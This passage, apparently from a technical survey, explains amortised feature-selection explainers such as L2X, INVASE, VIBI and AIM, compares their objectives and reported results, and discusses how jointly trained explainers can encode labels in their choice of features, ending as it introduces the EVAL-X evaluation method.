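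L2X also needs more computation as $k$ grows, because each additional feature requires another softmax over the whole input. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) consider this infeasible for large $k$ and use Gumbel top-$k$ to train an explainer that ranks image features. *Reservoir of Importance* (2026) describes the same method, with repeated softmaxes to make it differentiable. Other researchers avoid blurred selections. In *Revisiting Score Function Estimators for k-Subset Sampling*, Wijk, Vinuesa and Azizpour (2024) returned to the score-function estimator, reduced its variance and obtained exact samples with unbiased gradients. *Differentiable Knapsack and Top-k Operators via Dynamic Programming* (2026) presents smooth selection rules that also allow exact sampling.

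### What the weights mean

After training, L2X needs neither the noise nor the predictor. The explainer processes a new input once, ranks the features by weight and returns the top $k$, so the same input always gets the same explanation. When Chen and colleagues timed explanations for 10,000 inputs, L2X was faster than the other methods they tested. It took much less time than LIME or Kernel SHAP even with its training time included, and this advantage grows with the number of inputs.

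A higher weight means the explainer was more likely to show that feature to the predictor during training. In the example, "dull" has a weight of 2 and "plot" has 1, so a single draw is $e$ times (about 2.7 times) as likely to pick "dull". Only differences between weights within a review matter. Adding 5 to all four would change neither the selection probabilities nor the ranking, so a weight of 2 in one review doesn't mean the same as a weight of 2 in another.

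The weights also don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. "Dull" gets a high weight because it helps to predict the output, and "wonderful" could get the same weight in a positive review. A negative weight only makes a feature less likely to be selected, whereas a negative SHAP score means that the feature lowered the output.

The weights also don't add up to the prediction. The 61% chance for "dull" doesn't mean that the word contributed 61% of the output, and it can't be used to predict how much removing the word would lower the output. In the earlier example of a model that outputs 1 when two bits differ, both bits need high weights, but the weights don't show that the bits work only as a pair.

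The lower places in the ranking are less reliable than the top ones. If one word has a very high weight, it is drawn most of the time, and the order of the remaining words seldom affects the predictor. The objective discourages such a high weight, because ten draws of the same word provide less information than ten different words.

Training and use also differ in their masks. A soft mask has fractional entries, changes with every draw and often covers fewer than $k$ features, whereas the final selection fully includes or excludes each feature and always has exactly $k$. A word with a mask entry of 0.2 can influence the predictor during training and then be absent from the explanation. *You Only Train Once* (2025), a method for choosing informative genes, points out that a soft mask lets information from all inputs through at any temperature above zero. It uses the straight-through estimator,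 which Jang and colleagues had also described. The predictor receives a hard mask, and only the gradient calculation uses the soft one, so the gradient comes from a slightly different computation than the prediction does. Ahmed and colleagues left the straight-through estimator out of their beer-review comparison because it had worked badly in earlier research.

### Four synthetic data sets

Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on artificial data for which they knew the relevant features. Each input has ten numbers, drawn from a standard normal distribution except where noted, and a rule turns some of them into the probability of class 1:

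| Data set | Probability of class 1 is proportional to | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | $\exp(x_1x_2)$ | 1 and 2 |
| Orange skin | $\exp(x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2+x_4^2-4)$ | 1 to 4 |
| Nonlinear additive | $\exp(-100\sin(2x_1)+2\lvert x_2\rvert+x_3+e^{-x_4})$ | 1 to 4 |
| Switch | the orange-skin rule on features 2 to 5, or the additive rule on features 6 to 9 | 1 and the four in use |

The XOR data set is a continuous relative of the two-bit example. In the switch data set, $x_1$ is close to either 3 or −3, and its sign determines which rule applies. A feature like $x_1$, which decides which other features determine the output, is a control-flow feature. (The paper contradicts itself about which sign goes with which rule.)

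For each data set, Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the labels and then explained it with L2X and five other methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and three based on gradients or backpropagation. Each method ranked the ten features of each input, and the score was the median rank of the relevant ones. If the four relevant features take the first four places, the median is 2.5, the best possible score.

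L2X had the best ranks on the nonlinear additive and switch data. On XOR it tied for best with SHAP and DeepLIFT, which traces a prediction back through the network layer by layer. All methods were close to perfect on orange skin, where the ranks from L2X and LIME varied least from input to input.

These results support the main claim made for L2X, that it can handle features that act in combination and features whose relevance changes between inputs. The comparison did favour L2X in one respect, since Chen and colleagues set $k$ to the true number of relevant features. They also assumed from the networks' low error that the networks relied on the same features as the rules. This is reasonable for simple data, but the test checks explanations against the rule behind the data, and the network could have learned a slightly different one.

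The median also hides some failures. If a method ranks three of four relevant features in the first three places and the fourth last, the median is still a perfect 2.5. The switch data set has five relevant features for each input, so a method could put two of them in the last two places and still get a perfect median. An explainer could therefore ignore $x_1$ and get a perfect score, and Jethani and colleagues showed in 2021 that existing amortised explainers can leave out control-flow features.

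### Film reviews and handwritten digits

Real data has no list of relevant features. Chen and colleagues therefore introduced post-hoc accuracy, which is the share of inputs for which the black-box model keeps its prediction when every unselected feature is blank:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Bigl[\arg\max_y P_m\bigl(y\mid \tilde{x}_S^{(i)}\bigr)=\arg\max_y P_m\bigl(y\mid x^{(i)}\bigr)\Bigr].$$

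Here $\tilde{x}_S^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th test input with the unselected features set to zero, and the bracket equals 1 if the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. Like L2X's objective, this measure does not use the true label.

The first classifier was a convolutional network, which applies small filters to groups of three neighbouring words. It labelled 90% of test reviews correctly. L2X selected ten words per review, and the classifier kept its label for just over 90% of reviews when given only those words. The second classifier was a hierarchical LSTM with about the same accuracy. It reads each sentence word by word and then reads the sequence of sentences. For this model L2X selected one whole sentence per review, so it could not draw the same sentence twice.

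The third model distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s with 99.7% accuracy. Chen and colleagues divided each image into 49 square patches of 16 pixels each, and L2X selected four patches per image.

| Model | Selected features | Post-hoc accuracy | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, film reviews | 10 words | just over 90% | 84.4% |
| Hierarchical LSTM, film reviews | 1 sentence | 84.9% | 77.4% |
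| Convolutional network, digits 3 and 8 | 4 of 49 patches | 95.8% | not measured |

(The paper's text gives 84.4% instead of 84.9% for the LSTM.) The single sentence preserved the label less often than the ten words did, even though it was usually longer, since sentences in these reviews average more than 20 words. L2X could pick the ten words from anywhere a review expressed an opinion, but selecting a sentence meant including whatever surrounded the decisive word.

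The predictor for the first classifier averages the embeddings of the words it receives, so it ignores their order. The classifier it imitates uses filters that cover three words in a row, so its output can depend on word order. During training, L2X therefore favours words that are informative regardless of order, even if the classifier's output depended on a particular phrase.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people agreed with the classifier by showing workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, only the selected words from 500 reviews. The workers judged whether each review was positive or negative, and their combined judgement matched the classifier's label for 84.4% of reviews. Chen and colleagues compare this with 83.3% for people who read full reviews in another study, and conclude that the selected words can help people understand the model. With 500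 reviews, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the two figures are practically equal. Workers found some selections neutral, and Chen and colleagues put these in neither class and don't report how many there were. If the 84.4% excludes them, it covers only the clearer cases.

Human agreement also measures something different from faithfulness to the model. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the key words convey an attitude, so a person can infer the sentiment from them. If a classifier relied on odd cues, such as an actor's name, a correct explanation would score badly with human readers.

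The tests on real data don't compare L2X with any other explanation method or with a random choice of words. A classifier with two possible outputs can keep its label by chance, so it is hard to judge how much of the 90% is due to L2X's selection.

### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

A more basic problem with post-hoc accuracy is that Chen and colleagues approximate the value-only prediction, $P_m(y\mid x_S)$, with the classifier's output on a blanked review, $P_m(y\mid\tilde{x}_S)$. The value-only prediction is an average over complete reviews, but the blanked review is a single artificial text with ten words and hundreds of blanks, unlike anything the classifier trained on.

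The film-review classifier's training data contained long stretches of blanks, because Chen and colleagues cut or padded every review to 400 words, well above the average length. These blanks formed a single block next to the intact text. When only ten scattered words are left, however, a filter that covers three words often receives one word between two blanks, which almost never happens in a full review.

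Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show the harm this can do. Their image classifier correctly detected a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Blanking parts of scans systematically shifted predictions towards "healthy". They call such a shift missingness bias, and measure it as the KL divergence between the model's class frequencies on blanked and on complete inputs.

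The bias can raise or lower post-hoc accuracy. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels most blanked reviews negative. A negative review then keeps its label whichever words the explainer selects, so even a useless selection counts as a success. A positive review may lose its label even if the explainer found the words that mattered. Average accuracy over both kinds of review can therefore be fairly high and still be a poor measure of the selections.

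The digit images pose a further problem because L2X hides pixels by setting them to zero, which is the same black as the background. An 8 differs from a 3 mainly by the strokes that close its loops on the left, so hiding those strokes makes it look like a 3. Hiding pixels can therefore create evidence for the other class as well as remove evidence.

To address this, some researchers fill the gaps with plausible content so that the input looks natural again, but the filling can introduce new errors. Others train the model on blanked inputs or change its architecture, which requires access to the model. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and fit a small linear correction to its outputs, so that its predictions on blanked inputs match those on complete ones. Other tests that delete or replace words raise the same concern, and *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and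 Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues for testing explanations on inputs that resemble the training data.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It removes the features that an explanation method ranks highest, trains a new model on the altered data and measures how far accuracy falls. The new model is trained on inputs with blanks, so they are no longer unfamiliar, but it may rely on features that the original model ignored. If two features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed, even if the original model used only one.

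## Later versions of the method, 2019 to 2022

L2X selects the same number of features for every input, although the sentiment of one film review may depend on a single harsh word and that of another on a dozen mild remarks. Its weights also don't show which class a feature supports. Three later methods kept the trained explainer but changed these and other parts of the design.

Choosing the number $k$ is difficult because L2X needs new training for each value, and the resulting rankings may disagree. In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained L2X on film reviews with $k$ set to 5, 10 and 20. For an enthusiastic review of a dance show, the explainer with $k = 5$ selected "amazing", the one with $k = 10$ omitted it, and the one with $k = 20$ ranked it ninth. A larger $k$ also didn't reliably improve post-hoc accuracy,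 which on news articles rose from 85.8% with five words to 90.1% with ten, then fell to 88.8% with twenty.

### INVASE: a price for each feature

Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number of features vary by putting a price on each one. For every input $x$, their explainer should pick the subset $S(x)$ that minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x_{S(x)})\bigr)+\lambda\,|S(x)|.$$

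The first term is the divergence between the full and the value-only prediction, and the second adds $\lambda$ for every selected feature.

INVASE's objective differs from L2X's mainly in adding a penalty on the number of selected features. Yoon's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine*, which has a chapter on INVASE, lists the use of KL divergence instead of mutual information as a difference. But by the theorem of Chen and colleagues, the subset of a given size that maximizes mutual information also minimizes the divergence.

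The earlier three-bit example shows how the penalty $\lambda$ for each feature works. For the input $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=1$, the expected code length is 1 bit if the explainer shows nothing, 0.637 bits if it shows $a$, and 0.469 bits if it shows $a$ and $c$. Showing $a$ therefore reduces the expected length by 0.363 bits, and adding $c$ reduces it by another 0.168. If $\lambda$ is below 0.168 bits, the best explainer shows both features. If $\lambda$ is between 0.168 and 0.363 bits, it shows only $a$, and above that it shows nothing. The user still has to choose $\lambda$, but with the same $\lambda$ the explainer can show two features for one input and ten for another.

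INVASE's explainer gives each feature its own probability of selection, and a separate random draw for each feature decides whether the mask includes it. The predictor receives the mask along with the selected values, so the zeros for hidden features are not ambiguous. A third network, the baseline, predicts from all the features. The gradient for the explainer's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\ell_{\text{pred}}(x,z)-\ell_{\text{base}}(x)+\lambda|z|\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\Bigr],$$

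where $\pi_\theta(z\mid x)$ is the probability of drawing mask $z$, $|z|$ is the number of features it shows, and the two losses $\ell$ are the cross-entropies of the predictor and the baseline. This is the score-function estimator that Lei and colleagues used for their text selections. Researchers in reinforcement learning call it a policy gradient. It uses only the value of the cost, so it works with a count of features, which has no useful derivative.

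The baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Suppose a patient's death was hard to predict even from all the features, so the baseline's loss is 2.0. The predictor's loss is 2.1 with a good mask and 2.6 with a bad one of the same size. Without the baseline, an update after either mask would lower that mask's probability by a similar amount. Subtracting 2.0 leaves 0.1 and 0.6, so the bad mask is now pushed down six times as strongly. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average gradient, because the baseline is the same for every mask and the probabilities of all masks always add up to 1.

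Covert and colleagues point out that INVASE's predictor and baseline both learn from the true labels. In the terms of Puli and colleagues, this form of INVASE explains the data rather than a model, although Yoon notes that a model's outputs can replace the labels.

Yoon tested INVASE on artificial data with 11 independent features and 10,000 training examples per data set. Three data sets used L2X's XOR, orange-skin and additive rules, and three more switched between two of these rules according to the sign of feature 11. In one of these, the XOR rule applies when feature 11 is negative and the orange-skin rule applies otherwise. Counting feature 11 itself, three features matter for the first group of inputs and five for the second. In the table, "found" is the share of relevant features that a method selected, and "wrong" is the share of its selections that were irrelevant:

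| Method | Three relevant: found | Three relevant: wrong | Five relevant: found | Five relevant: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE | 99.5% | 24.6% | 100% | 0.4% |
| L2X, $k=3$ | 71.1% | 28.9% | 57.2% | 4.6% |
| L2X, $k=4$ | 81.0% | 39.2% | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| L2X, $k=5$ | 89.9% | 46.0% | 84.6% | 15.4% |

L2X selects the same number of features, $k$, for every input, so no single value suits both groups. With $k=3$, it can find at most 60% of the relevant features when there are five, and with $k=5$, at least 40% of the features it selects are irrelevant when only three matter. INVASE's figures imply that it selected about four features per input in the first group and five in the second.

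Both methods had perfect scores on the XOR and orange-skin data, and INVASE did better on the other four data sets. (The dissertation gives $k=4$ for the XOR data, but L2X could have had a perfect score there only with $k=2$.) The gap widened when Yoon added 89 irrelevant features. On the XOR data, L2X then found only 6.1% of the relevant features, while INVASE still found them all. On the data set in the table, INVASE found only 66.3% of the relevant features, and 40.5% of its selections were wrong.

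When the data switched between the XOR and additive rules, INVASE almost never selected feature 11, the control-flow feature, for the XOR group. According to Yoon, the explainer uses feature 11 to choose the other features, so the predictor does not need it and can, in effect, learn a separate network for each group. INVASE did much worse in later tests that counted such omissions as failures.

Yoon tested INVASE on real records from 40,409 heart-failure patients, each with 31 features. INVASE selected 42.5% of the features on average, or about 13 per patient, with a standard deviation of 18.4 percentage points. It selected 53.2% for patients with diabetes and 39.3% for those without. Thirteen features are a long explanation for a doctor to read, so the penalty for selecting features mainly removed irrelevant ones here.

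The experiment on these records tested whether a network predicts deaths better from the selected features. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a patient who died gets a higher risk score than one who survived. For deaths within three years, AUROC was 0.722 with INVASE's selections, 0.720 with all features and 0.609 with L2X's selections. In a second data set of 38,001 people, AUROC for deaths from prostate cancer within ten years was 0.673 with INVASE's selections, 0.657 with all features and 0.583 with L2X's selections. INVASE discarded more than half of the heart-failure features without harming prediction, but it improved only slightly on using all features.

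### VIBI: a charge for information about the input

A limit on the number of words doesn't prevent repetition. *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach* (Bang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) compares "great, great" with "great, thought provoking" as explanations of a review that uses "great" many times. Both contain the same number of selected units, but the first is redundant. The paper's method, VIBI, aims to limit the content of an explanation as well as its length.

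It borrows the information bottleneck, a principle for learning compressed representations. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) had already adapted the principle to neural networks. With $T=z\odot X$ for the masked input, VIBI's objective is

$$\max\; I(T;Y)-\beta\,I(X;T).$$

The first term rewards information that the explanation gives about the black-box model's output, as in L2X. The second penalizes information that the explanation keeps about the input, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

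Neither term is computable directly. For the first, Bang and colleagues use the same lower bound as L2X, with a trained predictor $Q$. For the second they need an upper bound. The masked input depends only on the input and the mask, so

$$I(X;T)\le I(X;z)+H(X).$$

The information between input and mask is the average of $\log p(z\mid X)/p(z)$. Here $p(z)$ is how often the explainer draws mask $z$ over all inputs, which is hard to calculate. Replacing it with a fixed reference distribution $r(z)$ can only raise the average, because the difference is a KL divergence. After dropping the constants, the objective becomes

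$$\max\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log Q(Y\mid T)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_X\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(z\mid X)\,\|\,r(z)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

With $\beta=0$, VIBI is the same as L2X. It keeps L2X's fixed $k$ and $k$ Gumbel-softmax draws, so the $\beta$ penalty applies in addition to the limit of $k$ features.

The derivation is valid, but the bound is too loose to support the original aim. No explanation can contain more information about a text than the text's own entropy $H(X)$, so the first inequality would hold even without the term $I(X;z)$. Training actually penalises a selection distribution for differing from the reference. That penalty depends on the weights, not the words, so "great, great" and "great, thought provoking" receive the same penalty if their weights are the same.

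*Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining (XCR)* (2022) describes the extra term as raising the entropy of the selection distribution. In the earlier example, "the plot was dull", the words had selection probabilities of 0.08, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.61 in one draw. If the reference distribution is uniform over the four words, the divergence is 0.49 bits and the penalty at $\beta=0.1$ is 0.049 bits. More even probabilities would reduce the penalty.

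This may still help in practice. Bang and colleagues measured how often the predictor reproduced the black-box model's label, first from the soft masks of training and then from the hard selection that a user would receive. Their black-box models were an LSTM for film reviews and a convolutional network for all ten digits:

| Selection | L2X, soft | L2X, hard | VIBI, soft | VIBI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
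| 5 words | 73.8% | 63.8% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| 1 sentence | 87.6% | 72.7% | 87.7% | 73.1% |
| 4 digit patches | 95.3% | 65.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% |
| 6 digit patches | 95.7% | 51.1% | 95.6% | 70.1% |

The drop in accuracy from soft to hard masks shows how much both predictors relied on the small amount of information that soft masks let through from unselected features. With six patches, L2X's predictor lost almost half its accuracy and did worse than with four. VIBI reduced the problem on digits but made little difference on reviews. The best $\beta$ followed no clear pattern. For hard selections of six patches, 0.001 was much better than 0.1 (85.8% against 70.1%), but for ten patches 0.1 was better (93.3% against 83.5%).

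Mechanical Turk workers judged the sentiment of reviews from five selected words. They matched the classifier's label 44.7% of the time with VIBI's words and 35.6% with L2X's. These figures count "neutral" answers as misses, and workers gave fewer of them for VIBI's words (22%) than for L2X's (46%). Among the answers that named a sentiment, about 57% matched the label with VIBI's words and 65% with L2X's. VIBI's words therefore sounded more opinionated but misled people more often. Graduate students also rated, from 0 to 5, how well the selected patches captured a digit's key characteristics. VIBI averaged 3.5, about the same as a gradient method, and L2X averaged 1.9.

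Bang and colleagues also tried using explanations to decide when to trust a model. Their model predicted whether a T-cell receptor, a protein on immune cells, binds to a given fragment of another protein. It detected 79% of the binding pairs in the database that supplied its training data, but only 40% in a second database. In the second database, its scores were significantly higher for receptors whose selected amino acids matched those of a known binder, so they propose accepting a positive prediction when the selected amino acids match. But the second database contained only binding pairs, so the test couldn't show whether false positives also have such matches.

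### AIM: a weight for every feature and class

Vo and colleagues' method, AIM, addresses the second limit of L2X. Its explainer returns a table of weights $W_x$ with a row for each feature and a column for each class. These weights are the coefficients of a local linear model, as in LIME, rather than the Shapley values that other researchers trained networks to output. AIM trains one network to produce the coefficients, instead of fitting a new model for every input, and a second network, the selector, to select which deletions to learn from.

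For each input, the selector gives every feature a probability, and random draws produce a mask $z$. The black-box model labels the masked input, and the explainer has to predict this label, $\tilde y$, by adding up the weights of the features that remain:

$$\mathcal{L}_1=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathrm{CE}\bigl(\tilde y,\;\mathrm{softmax}(W_x^{\top}z)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where CE is the cross-entropy. Suppose a review contains "dull", with weights of 2 for negative and 0 for positive, and "charming", with weights of 0 and 1.5. With both words present, the totals are 2 and 1.5, and the softmax gives "negative" a probability of 62%. Without "dull" the totals are 0 and 1.5, and the probability falls to 18%. In the text experiments no weight could be negative, so evidence against one class appears as weight for another.

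Random deletions of a long review seldom leave enough evidence for the original label. A second loss, $\mathcal{L}_2$, therefore trains the selector with L2X's bound on mutual information, using the black-box model's label for the full input. The complete objective is

$$\min\;\mathcal{L}_1+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_2+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\|W_x\|_{2,1}\bigr],$$

where the last term pushes weights towards zero and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance. Gumbel-softmax makes each yes-or-no draw differentiable. Training involves no $k$. Afterwards the user takes the column for the class of interest and reads off as many of the top features as desired, so the first five are always among the first ten.

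With ten words per text, AIM had the highest post-hoc accuracy on all three text data sets:

| Data set | AIM | L2X | LIME | VIBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 99.6% | 84.8% | 79.0% | 56.8% |
| Hate speech | 93.0% | 75.3% | 80.6% | 67.3% |
| News topics | 97.9% | 90.1% | 86.6% | 66.6% |

AIM's selector and explainer both contributed to its score on film reviews. Ranking words by the selector's probabilities instead of the explainer's weights lowered the score to 80.2%, and training the explainer on random deletions lowered it to 61.7%. Training AIM and explaining the reviews took 11 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for L2X and over nine hours for LIME. AIM also beat INVASE on two small tables of data, by 94% to 91% and by 99% to 82%. On digit images, Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the model's gradients, kept the label more often than AIM.

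The comparison favours AIM because post-hoc accuracy depends on how the black-box model responds to masked inputs, and AIM trains on those responses. L2X and VIBI query the model only on complete inputs. If the model behaves oddly when most words are missing, AIM can score well by learning to exploit that behaviour.

Vo and colleagues also used AIM to select the ten words that best supported each class, whatever the classifier had originally predicted. Given only these words, the classifier predicted the requested class for 98.1% of film reviews when that class was one sentiment and 99.0% when it was the other. AIM can evidently separate the evidence for each sentiment. But if ten words can produce either label for almost any review, getting the original label from ten words is weak evidence that the classifier relied on them. The rates were lower for the four news topics, ranging from 54.6%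 to 84.7%.

Thirty students also judged the sentiment of 50 reviews from ten words per review. Excluding neutral answers, they were right 90.1% of the time with AIM's words, 83.0% with L2X's and 84.1% with LIME's. AIM often selects the same word more than once, and its list for one review began "worst, worst, worst". Vo and colleagues treat such repetition as an advantage, because duplicates and synonyms improve a method's score on their measure of brevity, whereas Bang and colleagues designed VIBI to avoid repetition.

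The four methods differ as follows:

| Method | Objective | Control of subset size | Gradient estimator | Meaning of a weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Maximise information about the model's output | User fixes $k$ before training | Gumbel-softmax, $k$ draws over all features | Relative chance of selection in one draw |
| INVASE | Minimise the divergence from the full prediction, plus a price per feature | Price $\lambda$; the number varies by input | Score function with a baseline | Probability of selecting the feature |
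| VIBI | L2X's objective, minus a charge for selections that differ from a reference distribution | User fixes $k$ before training | Gumbel-softmax, $k$ draws over all features | Relative chance of selection in one draw |
| AIM | Match the model's labels on masked inputs with a linear model, plus a mutual-information term and a penalty on weights | User picks a number after training | Gumbel-softmax, one yes-or-no draw per feature | Support for one class in a local linear model |

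## How the selection itself can carry the answer

L2X, INVASE and VIBI score a selection by how well a predictor performs with it, and they train that predictor jointly with the explainer. The predictor receives only the selected features, but the explainer receives the whole input. The explainer can therefore classify the input and pass the class to the predictor through its choice of features, regardless of their values. This is called encoding, which means that the choice of features contains more information about the output than their values do.

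*Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation* (Liang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) describes an explainer that hides the first half of the features for positive inputs and the second half for negative ones. The predictor can then classify every film review correctly just by checking which half is blank, without using any of the words, and the "explanation" of a positive review is its second half. Liang and colleagues named this the combinatorial shortcuts problem.

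Text researchers had noticed this problem a year earlier in explainers and predictors like those of Lei and colleagues. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* gives the example of an explainer that selects one comma from every text of one class and one full stop from every text of the other. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) tested Lei and colleagues' method for this behaviour on beer reviews, with a strict limit on the length of selections. The explainer tended to select colour words, such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most reviews of a beer's appearance start with its colour, so an explainer can use some colours to signal a good rating and others to signal a bad one. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a model given the full text. Colour is part of a beer's appearance, though, so these selections suggest a code but don't prove one. Papers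 on text call the problem degeneration, and *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) attributes it to predictors powerful enough to pick up any trivial pattern that separates the classes.

### How much a selection can carry

If an explainer can choose among $M$ masks, its choice can carry up to $\log_2 M$ bits. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so the choice of one pixel can carry up to 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits. In L2X's test on film reviews, the explainer selected ten of 400 word positions. There are about $2.6\times10^{19}$ ways to do that, enough to carry 64 bits, and the label "positive" or "negative" takes only 1 bit.

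The predictor can use the information carried by the selection only if it can tell which features are hidden. INVASE gives it the mask directly. L2X replaces hidden features with zeros, so the predictor can tell that any nonzero feature was selected.

A code can also combine the mask with the selected values. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an example in which the output is the sum of two independent fair bits. The explainer shows only the first bit for the input (1, 1), only the second for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and nothing for (0, 0). The four masked inputs all differ, so the predictor can recover both bits and always get the sum right. If the predictor knew only the value of one bit, two sums would be equally likely.

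### Why joint training rewards a code

In the three-bit example of Puli and colleagues, the output follows $a$ if $c=1$ and $b$ if $c=0$. An explainer that shows whichever bit the output follows has a value-only code length of 0.637 bits. A predictor that also reads the mask can infer $c=1$ when it receives $a$, because otherwise the explainer would have shown $b$. This raises the predicted probability that the output equals $a$ from 0.7 to 0.9, and the code length falls to 0.469 bits, the minimum.

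Other explainers reach the same minimum with much worse selections. In the table, the "likely output" is the one with probability 0.9:

| What the explainer shows | Features shown, on average | Code length if the predictor reads the mask | Code length from values alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bit that matters, and $c$ | 2 | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits |
| The bit that matters | 1 | 0.469 bits | 0.637 bits |
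| $a$ if the likely output is 1, $b$ if it is 0 | 1 | 0.469 bits | 0.881 bits |
| $a$ if the likely output is 1, nothing if it is 0 | 0.5 | 0.469 bits | 0.941 bits |

The last two explainers encode the answer entirely in which feature they select, so the predictor can ignore the feature's value. For the input $a=0$, $b=1$, $c=0$, the likely output is 1, so both explainers show $a=0$. A person given this explanation would take it as evidence for an output of 0.

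The four explainers score the same in joint training because the predictor does equally well with each. If each selected feature carries a penalty, as in INVASE, the last explainer scores best at any penalty above zero, even though it is the worst of the four by the value-only measure. The penalty is meant to keep explanations short, but here it favours an explainer that encodes the answer in its choice of features.

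The lower bound in L2X's derivation does not prevent this, because it holds for a fixed subset. When the explainer chooses the subset based on the input, the predictor in the second row gains $1-0.469=0.531$ bits, whereas the value-only prediction gains $1-0.637=0.363$. The quantity that L2X maximises can therefore exceed the information in the values. As Liang and colleagues put it, the predictor learns the probability of the output given both the selected values and the mask, rather than the values alone. The predictor needs to know which features it has received, since a value of 0.3 means different things in different columns. Chen and colleagues accordingly defined a separate predictive distribution for each subset, but a problem arises when the mask also depends on the features it hides.

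*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) compares joint training to a study without random assignment. Uranium miners may live as long as other people, but miners are usually stronger than average, so the comparison can hide the harm that mining does. Similarly, the predictor receives each mask only with the inputs for which the explainer chose it, so it can't separate the effect of the visible values from the effect of whatever made the explainer choose that mask.

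Bai and colleagues demonstrated the effect with an attention model for film reviews. They added the same four symbols, A, B, C and D, to every review, and let the model attend only to these and to the review's first five words. The symbols carried no information about sentiment, but in one version the trained model put 68% of its attention on A in positive reviews and 93% on B, C and D in negative ones. A second version, with a different network after the attention step, put 17% of its attention on the symbols in positive reviews and 85% in negative ones. Attention is closely related to L2X but gives every word a weight instead of selecting a few. The experiment still shows that ordinary training can produce a code that nobody built in.

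### One feature can be enough

Jethani and colleagues proved two results about jointly trained methods. The first assumes that the input fully determines the class, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that the penalty rises with every selected feature. Under these conditions, the best explainer and predictor never use more than one feature per input.

Suppose we assign a different feature to each class. The explainer identifies the class from the whole input and selects only the feature assigned to it, and the predictor outputs the class matched to that feature. Every prediction is correct, so no other pair of networks can predict better, and selecting more features would only add to the penalty. The proof doesn't use the features' values, so if the predictor's input shows which pixel the explainer selected, even a corner pixel that is black in every image can stand for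 the digit 7.

The same construction works when the output is uncertain. The predictor can store a list of probability distributions and use the mask as an index to it. If the list has $L$ entries, the explainer needs at most $J$ features per input, where $J$ is the smallest number for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{J}\binom{d}{i}\ge L.$$

With 784 pixels and $J=2$, the sum is 307,721 possible selections. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, contains 70,000 images, so two pixels would be enough to give every image its own selection. The predictor could then reproduce a black-box model's exact probabilities for each image without using any pixel's value.

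The second result concerns control-flow features, such as $c$ in the three-bit example. Jethani and colleagues assume that the output comes from a decision tree in which each branch ends in a rule with its own set of features. They compare an explainer that selects both the features in the final rule and the control-flow features that led to it with one that selects only those in the final rule. Because each rule has a different set of features, the second explainer's mask identifies the branch, and the predictor can apply the right rule. Both explainers allow equally good predictions, but the second has a smaller penalty because it selects fewer features. The best jointly trained pair therefore leaves out the control-flow features, just as the explainer in the second row of the table leaves out $c$.

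Their medical example is a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If its level is abnormal, images of the heart show how severe the disease is. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. A jointly trained explainer can show the heart images for one patient and the chest X-ray for another without showing troponin, so a doctor would not learn that the blood test determined which scan mattered.

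L2X limits the number of selected features to $k$ but does not penalize each one. Jethani and colleagues argue that it has the same two problems when the user chooses the smallest $k$ that still gives good predictions. With a larger $k$, L2X can also select a control-flow feature, but its objective does not favor that feature over an irrelevant one.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) extended the second result to cases where different branches may use the same features. Suppose a café's profit depends on hot drinks below 20°C and on iced drinks above it. An explainer can show the temperature on cold days and hide it on warm ones, so a blank signals a warm day to the predictor. The predictions stay just as good, with one fewer feature shown on every warm day. An explainer can therefore omit such a feature at least as often as its most common range occurs, which is half the time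 if the output depends on the sign of a standard normal variable.

These proofs show that codes score at least as well as selections that don't encode the answer, and often better. They don't show that training will produce a code, and Ellinson and colleagues point out that it may not.

### EVAL-X: testing selections with random masks

Detecting a code requires a predictor that has never learned from the explainer's masks. Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, which trains an evaluator $q$ on random masks by solving

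$$\max_q\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\bigl[\log q(y\mid m(x,r))\bigr].$$

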